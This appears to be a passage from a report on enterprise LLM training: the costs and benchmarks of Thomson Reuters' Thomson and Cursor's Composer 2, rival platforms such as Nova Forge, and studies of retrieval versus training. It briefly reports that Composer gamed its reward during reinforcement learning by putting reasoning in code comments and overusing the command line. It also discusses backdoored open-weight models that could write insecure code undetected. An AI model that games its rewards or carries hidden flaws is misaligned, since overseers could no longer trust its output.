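| Scientists and engineers | 30 people for two years at $400,000 a year | $24 million |
| Experiments and earlier versions | An average of 184 processors for a year at $5 an hour | About $8 million |
| Experts, data suppliers, storage and other costs | The remainder | About $7.5 million |

**Staff** were probably the largest expense. Lorica puts the core team at roughly 30 scientists and engineers. Some came from Safe Sign, a 15-person start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in August 2024. It had grown into a 50-person research group by the end of 2025, according to Thomson Reuters (2025). If all 50 had worked only on Thomson for two years at $400,000 a year each, their pay alone would have used up the $40 million.

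**Experiments** can easily cost more than the final run. To find a good merging method, the team tested four learning rates with four amounts of text, from 20 billion to 200 billion tokens. Training all 16 combinations separately would take 1.4 trillion tokens, seven times the final selection. The team never had more than 368 B200s at once, twice the average assumed in the table. Thomson Reuters (2026) also says it changed the starting model "many times" as better open models came out, so some of the money went on versions it never released.

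Legal experts wrote more than 11,000 test items for 20 internal benchmarks. A further 35 attorney editors wrote and rated about 3,000 tasks for a blind comparison with other models. Thomson Reuters employs more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, so it could find people for this work much more easily than most companies could.

The start-up DatologyAI helped select the training text. The team also built a system to keep copies of data near the processors, which it estimates saved $1.4 million in transfer fees between February and August 2026.

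The list of costs doesn't include the price of Safe Sign, the decades of legal writing behind the training data, or the search products the model learned to use. A company without these would have to spend more than $40 million to repeat the project, or accept a weaker result.

A new version should be much cheaper, because Thomson Reuters can reuse most of this work. The team went from its first experiments with Qwen3.5 to finished models in three months. On the assumptions in the table, 30 people would cost $3 million for that time, and running all 368 processors throughout would cost about $4 million. That is still about 15 times the cost of the final run.

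The project's figures can also be used to check the earlier estimates for the bank. One pass through 200 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 operations by the six-operations rule. Continued pretraining took 36,300 processor-hours, so each processor did about 156 trillion useful operations per second, well below the 400 trillion assumed for the bank. Mixture-of-experts models are often hard to train efficiently. At this speed and $5 an hour, the bank's run on Small 4 would cost about $4,600 instead of $1,000, still far less than salaries.

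(Chen and colleagues report 12 times as many operations for this stage because they assume that the processors ran at 85% of their top speed. That is implausibly high. An EU company that counted this way could wrongly conclude that it had crossed the AI Act's threshold for retraining a model.)

### Thomson's test results

The table compares Thomson with its base model and Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the team's main comparison. All scores are percentages.

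| Test | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 test categories | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Harvey's test of legal agents | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Thomson is clearly better than Qwen3.5 at legal work and about level with Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has released stronger models since. Training slightly weakened some of the model's existing abilities, mostly coding, which the team did not try to improve.

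The overall gain of 5.5 points overstates how broadly useful the legal training was. Just over half of it comes from long documents and political neutrality. The team had changed the model's political answers in a separate step before the legal training, and the model already scored 74.6% on long documents after that step. That step should not have taught it to read long texts, so Qwen3.5's low score probably reflects a problem with how it ran on that test.

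The results for legal research, where every model used the same search tools, are also mixed. Thomson's reports covered 87% of what the experts wanted, compared with 82% for Qwen3.5, but their claims were slightly less well supported by their sources (83% against 85%). Thomson also scored slightly lower than Qwen3.5 on this measure in tax and journalism. Chen and colleagues emphasise the improvement from 71%, the score after the political adjustment. Much of the gain from citation training therefore seems to have come from repairing damage done by that adjustment.

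Training did reduce the cost of a good answer. When Qwen3.5 wrote three drafts and combined them into one, its average on four groups of tests rose from about 65% to 71.2%. Thomson scored 71.9% with a single attempt, at roughly a quarter of the running cost.

In the blind comparison, the attorney editors preferred Thomson to each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. On legal questions, Thomson won 54% to 64% of the comparisons and lost 26% to 33%. The comparison tested whole products, because Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news while the other models had only web search. The editors found the answers about equally sound in law but thought Thomson's more complete and useful.

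The team also compared the full system with reduced versions of itself. On legal questions, it beat a version with only news search 57% of the time and lost 24%, but against a version with no tools it won 41% and lost 40%. Searching the news may have made the legal answers worse, or the editors may have judged answers mostly on how they read. Either way, it is hard to tell how much of Thomson's lead came from access to legal databases.

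### What Thomson does in CoCounsel

Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Lorica that Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for lawyers. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for much of the rest. Thomson is the default model for the Tabular Analysis feature, but administrators can choose another, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026).

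Thomson Reuters says Tabular Analysis can answer 100 questions about each of 10,000 documents, or a million answers in total. If Thomson Reuters saved 0.8 cents per answer, a job of that maximum size would cost $8,000 less, and 5,000 such jobs would pay back the $40 million. A company with a few thousand questions a month could never recover that much through lower running costs.

### Cursor's Composer 2

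Cursor offers its own model, Composer, alongside models from other developers. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Cursor trained the version released in March. The team started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. It chose Kimi after testing candidate models for programming knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they ran.

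Continued pretraining used mostly code, first in passages of up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 256,000. A short round of SFT followed. To test whether continued pretraining helped, the team trained a smaller Qwen model for three different durations and then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. The Composer report doesn't give the main run's token count or cost.

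Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in close copies of its product. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, which held a codebase and the tools Composer uses in Cursor, such as file editing, code search and a command line. A separate copy of Cursor's servers handled requests that needed them. This took hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster, spread over several regions.

Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones, so it added a penalty for length:

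penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). Raising x from 0 to 3 then adds 2 to the penalty, but raising it from 96 to 99 adds only 0.3. The model learned efficient habits from this penalty, such as making several tool calls at once.

The model also began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used the command line for everything instead of its other tools. The engineers watched for such behaviour and adjusted the rewards when it appeared. A Forge customer would need someone to do the same, because a rising score wouldn't reveal these problems.

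| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. That put it ahead of Opus 4.6 and close to GPT-5.4. CursorBench tasks have short, vague instructions and require changing a median of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. This makes the test more realistic for Cursor's users, but outsiders can't check the scores.

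The improvement on public tests is less certain. Moonshot, using its own set-up, reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would put Composer 2 less than a point ahead. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot reports 50.8 for Kimi, which still leaves Composer 2 ahead by 11 points. Training seems to have helped most on work that closely resembled the training tasks, which is the work that matters to Cursor.

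SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, has since bought Cursor. By early December 2026 it had renamed the tool Grok Build (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build…*, 2026). SpaceX could now build a coding model on Grok instead of Kimi. It would have to repeat the training but could keep the tasks, tests and virtual machines.

### The dispute over Chinese base models

In its launch announcement, Thomson Reuters mentioned "a strong open-source foundation" without naming it. Hron identified it as Qwen in an interview, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. The origin of such models has become a political issue in the United States.

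In April 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) singles out Composer 2. One of the chairs' concerns is that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. In July, according to an update from the committee, a White House official said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for doing this on a large scale.

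The chairs published a report on 20 November, summarised in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report calls the growing use of Chinese open models a security risk and warns that removing them later would take years. It recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing stronger American open models.

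The chairs also accept that companies have good reasons to use these models. In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they mention "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization". Thomson and Composer 2 support all three points. Thomson Reuters and Cursor each tested the alternatives on their own work and chose a Chinese model. After further training, both models came close to leading American ones.

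A company that runs the weights on its own servers sends no data to Alibaba or Moonshot, so the main remaining security risk is a tampered model that writes insecure code. Tests could miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, and further training might not remove it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some properties from pretraining may resist later changes, but they point out that research on this is still exploratory and has aimed at desirable properties, such as safety features that are hard to remove. That won't reassure a defence ministry worried about deliberately planted flaws.

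Political bias is easier to measure and to reduce. The Thomson team compared the model's internal activity on sensitive and neutral questions, found the direction in which the two differed, and edited the weights to suppress it. It then used DPO to reinforce the new behaviour. These steps took 210 processor-hours, cost about $1,100, and raised the political neutrality score from 51.5% to 85.3%. Later training raised it to 97.3%. Bias also varies widely among Chinese models. GLM-5.2 scored 91%, above Opus 4.8, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31%.

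However, the adjustment also lowered the share of acceptable answers on more than 11,000 safety test prompts from 93.6% to 78.8%. Further training raised it to 90.2%, still below the original Qwen's level. A company that changes a model's political answers should therefore repeat all its safety tests.

The warning that removal would take years seems too pessimistic for companies like these. Hron told Artificial Lawyer (*Thomson Is Coming, TR’s Own Legally-Trained LLM*, 2026) that his team can move its method to another open model, and the company has already done so repeatedly. A business that kept only the finished weights, without the training data and tests, would find switching much harder. Switching also makes sense only if a non-Chinese model is good enough.

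### What Forge would and wouldn't replace

A Forge customer would start from a French model, which avoids the dispute over Chinese weights. But Thomson Reuters and Cursor chose their base models by testing several developers' models on their own work. Forge is only known to work with Mistral's models, so a customer would give up that choice.

Forge could save a customer much of the engineering. The Thomson team wrote 28 extensions to Nvidia's NeMo-RL training software, along with systems for scheduling jobs, generating synthetic data and tracing each checkpoint back to its data. It also had to fix a subtle fault in the software, which should have compared attempts at the same task but grouped them by their full conversation history. Once two attempts had searched for different things, each ended up in its own group, and the model learned nothing from either. Mistral has trained large agents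 with its own software and has presumably dealt with faults like this.

If half of the Thomson Reuters team's time went on work that Forge can do, Forge could have saved about $12 million over two years, before Mistral's fees. Mistral's researchers might also have helped the team avoid some failed experiments, although the Apollo project suggests that the researchers would have needed some failed experiments of their own.

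Most of the remaining work depends on the customer. Mistral can't write 11,000 legal test questions without lawyers, and it doesn't own Thomson Reuters' databases or the tools that search them. Mistral could provide virtual machines for a coding agent, but only Cursor has its engineers' past sessions and a working copy of its product. The bank from the earlier examples would need loan officers to write test cases and a safe copy of its lending system to train the model in.

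## Amazon Nova Forge and the other rival platforms

Before Mistral launched Forge, companies could already buy training software instead of building it themselves. On 2 December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced Nova Forge, which lets customers train Amazon's Nova models on their own data. CNBC reported at launch that it costs $100,000 a year, not including computing or help from Amazon's engineers. AWS's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*, lists no price and refers customers to the AWS console for it.

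On a small project, this fee would far exceed the cost of computing. If a Nova model cost as much to train as Mistral Small 4, the bank from the earlier examples would spend $1,000 to $4,600 on computing for its continued pretraining, and the subscription would cost at least 20 times as much.

### Three checkpoints and Amazon's own data

Nova Forge offers checkpoints from the end of Nova's pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, provides a transcript of a launch session in which Karan Bhandarkar, a product manager at AWS, explained how to choose between them:

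- A modest set of example questions and answers suits the finished model.
- A large set of examples suits the mid-training checkpoint.
- A moderate amount of raw text, or worked examples of reasoning, also belongs in mid-training.
- A very large body of raw text suits the pretraining checkpoint.

The choice matters because of the learning rate, which controls how far each piece of text moves the weights. In its simplest form, training changes a weight like this:

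new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how much the error grows when the weight increases. If the gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.0003, the weight moves by 0.00015. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the same gradient moves the weight only a tenth as far. Developers usually lower the rate near the end of training, while they train the model on their best data, and they usually release open-weight base models after the rate has dropped. Nova's pretraining checkpoint comes from before the drop, so a customer's documents can still change the weights substantially.

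An early checkpoint is useful but not essential, because an engineer can raise the learning rate again on a finished open model. This tends to cause more forgetting, but Thomson Reuters got good results that way by merging the new weights with the old ones.

Amazon's training data may be worth more to customers than the checkpoints. Subscribers can mix their own text with datasets that Amazon selected for Nova, in preset proportions, at every stage from continued pretraining to SFT. HTX got similar replay data through its partnership with Mistral. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* says that mixing "significantly reduces" catastrophic forgetting, which is more believable than one presenter's claim at the session that Amazon had "solved" it.

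The published evidence comes from Amazon's own teams. AWS tested the mixing approach by sorting more than 16,000 customer comments into 1,420 categories, an average of about 11 comments per category, and reports a 17% improvement in F1 score. Amazon's shopping division started from the pretraining checkpoint and beat its existing model by about 10% on a test of shopping knowledge. Bhandarkar said the new model's general language scores rose too.

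### Reinforcement learning with the customer's own tools

Many hosted services let customers upload a short program that scores the model's answers. That isn't enough for a drug company whose scoring depends on laboratory software it can't easily copy. With Nova Forge, the model runs on Amazon's servers, and its answers go to the customer's system, which returns a score. Training then uses the score as usual.

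Customers can also control the model's whole attempt at a task with many steps. Cosine AI, a London start-up that helped design this feature, lets the model call its coding tools several times before sending back a score. The bank could connect a test copy of its lending system in the same way. The system would stay on the bank's computers, but Amazon's servers would still handle the loan cases and the model's answers.

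Nova Forge also has customers with the kind of private code that Mistral emphasises. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, trained Nova 2 Lite on its codebase in two stages. On AWS's product page, a GlobalFoundries director reports that the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at choosing equivalent function calls and by 16 at writing new code. The director doesn't say whether Sonnet could search the codebase. C3 AI's experience suggests that being able to do so could make a large difference.

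### Owning a model without holding its weights

Customers have limited ownership of the Nova models they train, although AWS tells them that "every model you build stays yours". AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* requires the trained model to stay in storage that Amazon manages. From there, customers can run it on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, or on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, which AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* covers. The software company WorkOS describes custom Nova models as not portable, and AWS documents no way to download them.

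A customer can therefore stop others from using its model but can't take the model to another supplier. If it leaves Amazon, it keeps its data and tests but has to train again on a different base model.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office agents (Amazon, 2026). This gave customers who want to hold the weights another option from Amazon. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes Ergo as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Its free licence lets customers modify the model and run it on their own hardware, subject to a use policy.

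Ergo is a strong competitor to Mistral Large 4. It scores 46% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Large 4 scores 30% in Amazon's run and 41% in Mistral's own. But Ergo is just as hard to train. Full training would need 220 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

AWS offers recipes for fine-tuning Ergo, but it promises access to early checkpoints and Amazon's own training data only for Nova. Amazon customers therefore have to choose between the deepest training and weights they can take elsewhere.

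### Reddit's moderation model

Reddit is the best-documented Nova Forge customer. It has more than 100,000 communities, many with their own rules, such as "Don't be a jerk". Rosa Català, an engineer at Reddit, said in the launch session that the company used separate add-ons to detect spam, harassment, violence and other problems. When a new kind of abuse appeared, collecting examples and training a model to catch it could take days or weeks.

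Reddit wanted one model that understood its communities well enough to replace many of these. General models were probably trained on a lot of Reddit, because most posts are public and the company licenses them to Google and OpenAI. Their training data is much less likely to include what moderators removed and why. Heath (2025) reports in *Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter* that Reddit used 23 years of moderation data.

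The team began with SFT and taught the model simple cases before harder ones. The model sorts content into categories and indicates how uncertain it is, so human reviewers can start with the doubtful cases. Reddit then tried continued pretraining from Nova's earliest checkpoint, on a mixture of its own data and Amazon's.

| Training | Reported change |
|---|---|
| SFT | Precision up 26 percentage points, recall up 16%, fewer separate systems |
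| Continued pretraining | 25% fewer missed threats |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Precision can't exceed 100%, so it must have been 74% or lower before the improvement. At least a quarter of the earlier flags in that comparison were wrong, so the improvement would save moderators a lot of work.

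The other numbers are harder to interpret because Català gave no starting values. If the old system missed 200 of every 1,000 rule-breaking posts, cutting misses by 25% would raise recall from 80% to 85%. If it missed only 40, recall would rise from 96% to 97%. A system can also miss fewer threats by flagging more innocent posts, and Català gave no precision figure for the second stage.

These were early results. In Heath's article, published on the day of the launch, Reddit's chief technology officer, Chris Slowe, says that Reddit had run a continued pretraining job only the week before. Amazon's head scientist told CNBC that the Reddit model beat large commercial models, but neither company has published a comparison with an open-weight model trained on the same data. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gain came from Nova Forge and how much from Reddit's data.

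Slowe now says on AWS's product page that Reddit is replacing several models with one more accurate model. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) described a new tool, tested in over 700 communities, that judges whether posts break the intent of a community's rules. It is unclear whether the tool uses the Nova model.

Reddit's case shows that a company doesn't always need the best base model. Nova had less than 5% of the business market in mid-2025, according to a survey CNBC cites, but Slowe told Heath that what mattered was "the Reddit expertness of the model". That makes sense for sorting posts, but less so for legal research, where a model also needs strong general reasoning.

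### What the other companies offer

**OpenAI**'s ordinary fine-tuning service accepted examples, preferences or a scoring program and kept the resulting weights on OpenAI's servers. In November 2023, the company also announced a programme in which its researchers would change every stage of training for selected customers and do extra pretraining. The legal software company Harvey used this programme to add the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law to a model. OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, so anyone can train those elsewhere.

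**Microsoft** offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models and some open models through Foundry, its AI development platform. Its staff can also help customers, as they did when HTX fine-tuned a small Microsoft model.

**Google** lets customers fine-tune its closed Gemini models in its cloud. Customers who want deeper training can rent Google's processors and train an open model such as Gemma.

**Thinking Machines Lab**, a member of the Nemotron Coalition, opened its Tinker service to everyone in December 2025. Customers write their own training loop, using basic commands such as "compute the gradient" and "update the weights", while Tinker runs the processors. Tinker trains LoRA adapters rather than all the model's weights. The company's own experiments found that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning, where each attempt gives the model little information, but fell behind when the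 model had to absorb a large amount of new text. Tinker is therefore better suited to a hedge fund that wants to train a model against a benchmark than to a bank that wants a model to learn from ten million pages of text.

**CoreWeave**, which rents out Nvidia processors, launched a platform also called Forge in autumn 2026. It had entered this market a year earlier with Serverless RL, a service for training agents by reinforcement learning.

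The table lists the Mistral and Amazon offers as of December 2026 and the others as of late 2025. Suppliers change their models and prices often, so a buyer should check the current terms.

| Platform | Base models | Training stages | Where training runs | Who keeps the weights | Price | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Forge | Mistral's | Pretraining to reinforcement learning | Mistral's or the customer's machines | Customer | By contract | Embedded scientists, optional |
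| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova | Continued pretraining to reinforcement learning | Amazon's cloud | Amazon, for the customer | $100,000 a year at launch, plus computing | Amazon engineers, at extra cost |
| Amazon's tools for open models | Ergo, Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Amazon's cloud | Customer | By use | Ready-made recipes |
| OpenAI fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI | By token or hour | Separate programme for selected customers |
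| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI's and some open models | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models | By use, plus hosting | By separate agreement |
| Google Gemini tuning | Gemini | SFT, preference optimisation | Google's cloud | Google | By token | By separate agreement |
| Tinker | Qwen, Llama and other open models | SFT, reinforcement learning, custom methods (LoRA only) | Thinking Machines' cloud | Customer can download them | By token | Published examples |
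| CoreWeave Serverless RL | Open models | Reinforcement learning (LoRA only) | CoreWeave's cloud | Customer can download them | By use | Published examples |

### Are rivals cloud-only?

When Mistral launched Forge in March 2026, it claimed that rival services ran only in the cloud. That was largely true of training. Nova Forge, Tinker and the fine-tuning services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all required customers to put their training data on the supplier's machines. A defence laboratory with secret documents could not have used any of them in the normal way.

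The claim was already wrong about running models. In August 2025, Google had made Gemini available on customers' own machines, including air-gapped ones, and Tinker's customers could download their trained weights. A company with the necessary engineers could also do all its training in its own data centre, using an open-weight model and Nvidia's free tools.

Mistral's claim is weaker now, because Ergo's customers can train and run it on their own hardware. Amazon also announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that customers can run Claude, though not train it, in their own data centres on AWS equipment. Mistral's claim still holds for Nova Forge, which launched only in Amazon's Virginia region and has since expanded to several others.

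### Do rivals offer only shallow control?

Mistral's other claim, that rivals gave customers only shallow control over training, was wrong from the start. Three months earlier, Amazon had begun selling continued pretraining from an early checkpoint, replay data from Amazon itself, and reinforcement learning in the customer's own systems. OpenAI had offered deep customisation to a few large customers since 2023.

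The claim was fairer when applied to standard fine-tuning services. A customer tuning Gemini could supply examples but couldn't choose the replay data or continue pretraining from an early checkpoint. But customers were gaining more control even over these services. AWS's *New serverless model customization capability in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) introduced fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for popular models without requiring customers to manage servers. Eight days after Mistral's launch, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) extended this to more open models, including GPT-OSS 120B. AWS now lets customers write their own training loop, much as Tinker does.

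Salamanca also claimed that no competitor sold embedded scientists as part of a training platform, which was true only in a narrow sense. Nova Forge customers could pay extra for Amazon's engineers, and Mistral's scientists are an optional extra too. Mistral may send people who know its models better or stay longer, but neither company publishes enough about these contracts to compare them.

Mistral still goes further than Nova Forge in two ways. It offers to design and pretrain a new model, while Nova Forge customers always start from Nova's weights. It also offers continued pretraining on the customer's machines, with help from the people who trained the base model. The bank would have little use for a new design, but the option to train on its own machines could lead it to choose Mistral if its loan files can't leave the building.

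## Retrieval against training in controlled experiments

Mistral argues that retrieval and light fine-tuning are not enough for many companies. Company projects rarely test this claim fairly. HTX, for example, never compared Phoenix with a general model that could search the same documents. Researchers have run fairer experiments since 2023. They either train a model on a set of documents or put the same documents in the same model's prompt, then ask the same questions in both cases.

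### Early results favoured retrieval

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on 910 multiple-choice questions about American events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. One version of each model could search the relevant Wikipedia articles, another was pretrained further on those articles, and a third was trained on ten paraphrases of each passage.

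| Model | No new information | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained on paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval scored much higher than training on the articles, which even lowered Llama 2's score below the 25% expected from random guessing. The trained models also did worse with retrieval than the original models, so training had probably damaged their ability to use a passage. But the test suited retrieval unusually well, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage that was also in the index.

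In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how SFT on new facts affects what a model already knows. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

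The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers elsewhere. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Suppose half the examples are unknown. If training stops when the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.1%. If training continues until the model has learned everything, the figure falls to 36.4%. Stopping early prevents most of the damage, but the model doesn't learn most of the new facts.

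The worst case was a training set with only unknown facts. After 50 passes through it, the model correctly answered just 56% of the questions it had reliably got right before. This may be because a model becomes more likely to give a newly learned answer even in unrelated contexts, an explanation that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) takes from earlier research.

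In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) got much better results by rewriting the documents before training. They used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, with 4,609 questions. Continued pretraining on the original text made Llama 3 8B slightly worse. They then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each document and write about how pairs and triples of them were related. This method, EntiGraph, produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount.

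Training on the new text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. The untrained model with retrieval scored 60.4%, and the trained model with retrieval scored 62.6%. Training alone therefore gave 80% of the benefit of retrieval, and adding training to retrieval raised accuracy by about two points. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 86.1% when given the right document but only 51.3% without it. The search found the right article 99.6% of the time, so the small model's errors came mostly from picking the wrong passage or misreading the right one.

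### Why a model needs to see a fact in many forms

Suppose the bank's manual says, "The credit officer for Lyon is Claire Martin." Training on that sentence makes the model more likely to produce "Claire Martin" after "The credit officer for Lyon is", but does little to help it answer "Lyon" when asked "Which region does Claire Martin cover?" Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

Repeating a sentence mostly trains the model to reproduce that sentence's exact wording. When Ovadia and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, its training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass through the articles, a sign of memorisation, but it answered hardly any more questions correctly. Paraphrases train the model to produce the same fact from different starting points. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases for all three models.

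The ways to restate a sentence are limited, though, so the new text also has to vary in content. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven prompts for explanations, case studies, implications, discussions and similar texts to rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results. With the same number of training tokens, single prompts gave 79% to 86% accuracy and all seven together gave 88%. An older method that used reinforcement learning to improve the rewriting stopped improving at 74% because its texts became too similar.

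With 3,200 rewrites per passage, SPA raised accuracy from 31.3% to 91.3%. The original model scored 91.4% when given the passages in its prompt. Training can therefore work as well as supplying the passages for simple questions, but it requires about 4,000 tokens of training text for every original token.

Rewriting can also connect facts that the original keeps apart. One page of the manual might send Lyon's exceptions to Claire Martin, and another might name Paul Roche as her deputy. A new text about Lyon and Roche can spell out the connection. If each new text has a small probability a of stating a particular connection, the probability that at least one of t texts states it is:

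1 − (1 − a)^t

When a is 1 in 1,000, this gives 63% after 1,000 texts, 86% after 2,000 and 98% after 4,000. Yang and colleagues use a fuller version, in which some connections are rarer than others, to explain why accuracy rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Their model also implies a limit, because rewriting can't supply a fact the documents neither state nor imply.

*KItCAT* (2026) tries another way to stop models from relying on exact wording, by hiding or replacing random tokens in the input text during training. This reduced overfitting and improved results further when combined with rewriting.

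### Training catches up on small collections

By 2025, better rewriting had closed much of the gap with retrieval. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B propose study strategies for each document, such as drawing analogies or arranging events on a timeline, and then write training text that followed them. The model trained on this text scored 66.3% on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with 15.9% when trained on repeated copies of the original articles and 65.9% without this extra training but with the right article in its prompt.

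On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the best trained version scored 26.8%, compared with 44.4% for the untrained model with the right filing in its prompt. Many of these questions require calculations or reasoning, which are easier when the figures are in the prompt.

The most useful comparison comes from *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers acknowledge support from Singapore's DSO, one of Forge's launch partners. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on equal parts rewritten documents and synthetic questions with explained answers, and wrote many of the documents to help with individual questions.

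| Documents | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles | Llama 3.1 | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories and articles | Qwen3 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical documents | Llama 3.1 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical documents | Qwen3 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Company filings | Llama 3.1 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Company filings | Qwen3 | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

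Training alone beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but by only 1.6 points on average across all six. Using both beat retrieval by 5.9 points. This is good evidence that the two methods complement each other, at least for small models. The evidence from company filings is the weakest, because that test has only 150 questions and Qwen3's gain of 1.4 points amounts to two of them.

Some of the gain probably comes from practice at answering questions rather than from new knowledge. Han and colleagues found that training a model on questions about medical documents helped it learn from rewritten stories. A fairer comparison would use a model trained to answer questions about other documents and then given retrieval.

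Fine-tuning on questions can look even better than this. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three older 7-billion-parameter models on events from 2024. Continued pretraining scored 32% to 39%, retrieval 65% to 75%, and supervised fine-tuning 81% to 88%. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the fine-tuning examples and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same short passages, so many test questions were probably near-duplicates of the training examples. The continued pretraining was also weak, because it used a small LoRA adapter and no rewriting.

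*EnronQA* (2025) uses data closer to a company's private files, with over 100,000 emails from 150 inboxes at the collapsed energy company Enron. Training LoRA adapters to memorise facts worked about as well as putting all the facts in the prompt, but retrieving only the relevant facts worked better than either. The emails have been public for two decades, so the models may already have seen some of them.

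Retrieval still helps models trained from scratch, even when they search text they were trained on. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained such models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, then let larger ones search either new text or text from their own training data. Searching the training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new text. A company that trains a model on its archive should therefore keep the archive searchable.

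### Answers spread over many documents

Ordinary retrieval runs one search and gives the model a few passages. This works badly if the answer depends on a chain of facts. Suppose an employee asks whether a borrower's guarantor has defaulted before. The loan file names the guarantor, but the default record doesn't mention the borrower, so a search based on the question will probably miss it. A model that reads the loan file first can then search for the guarantor's name.

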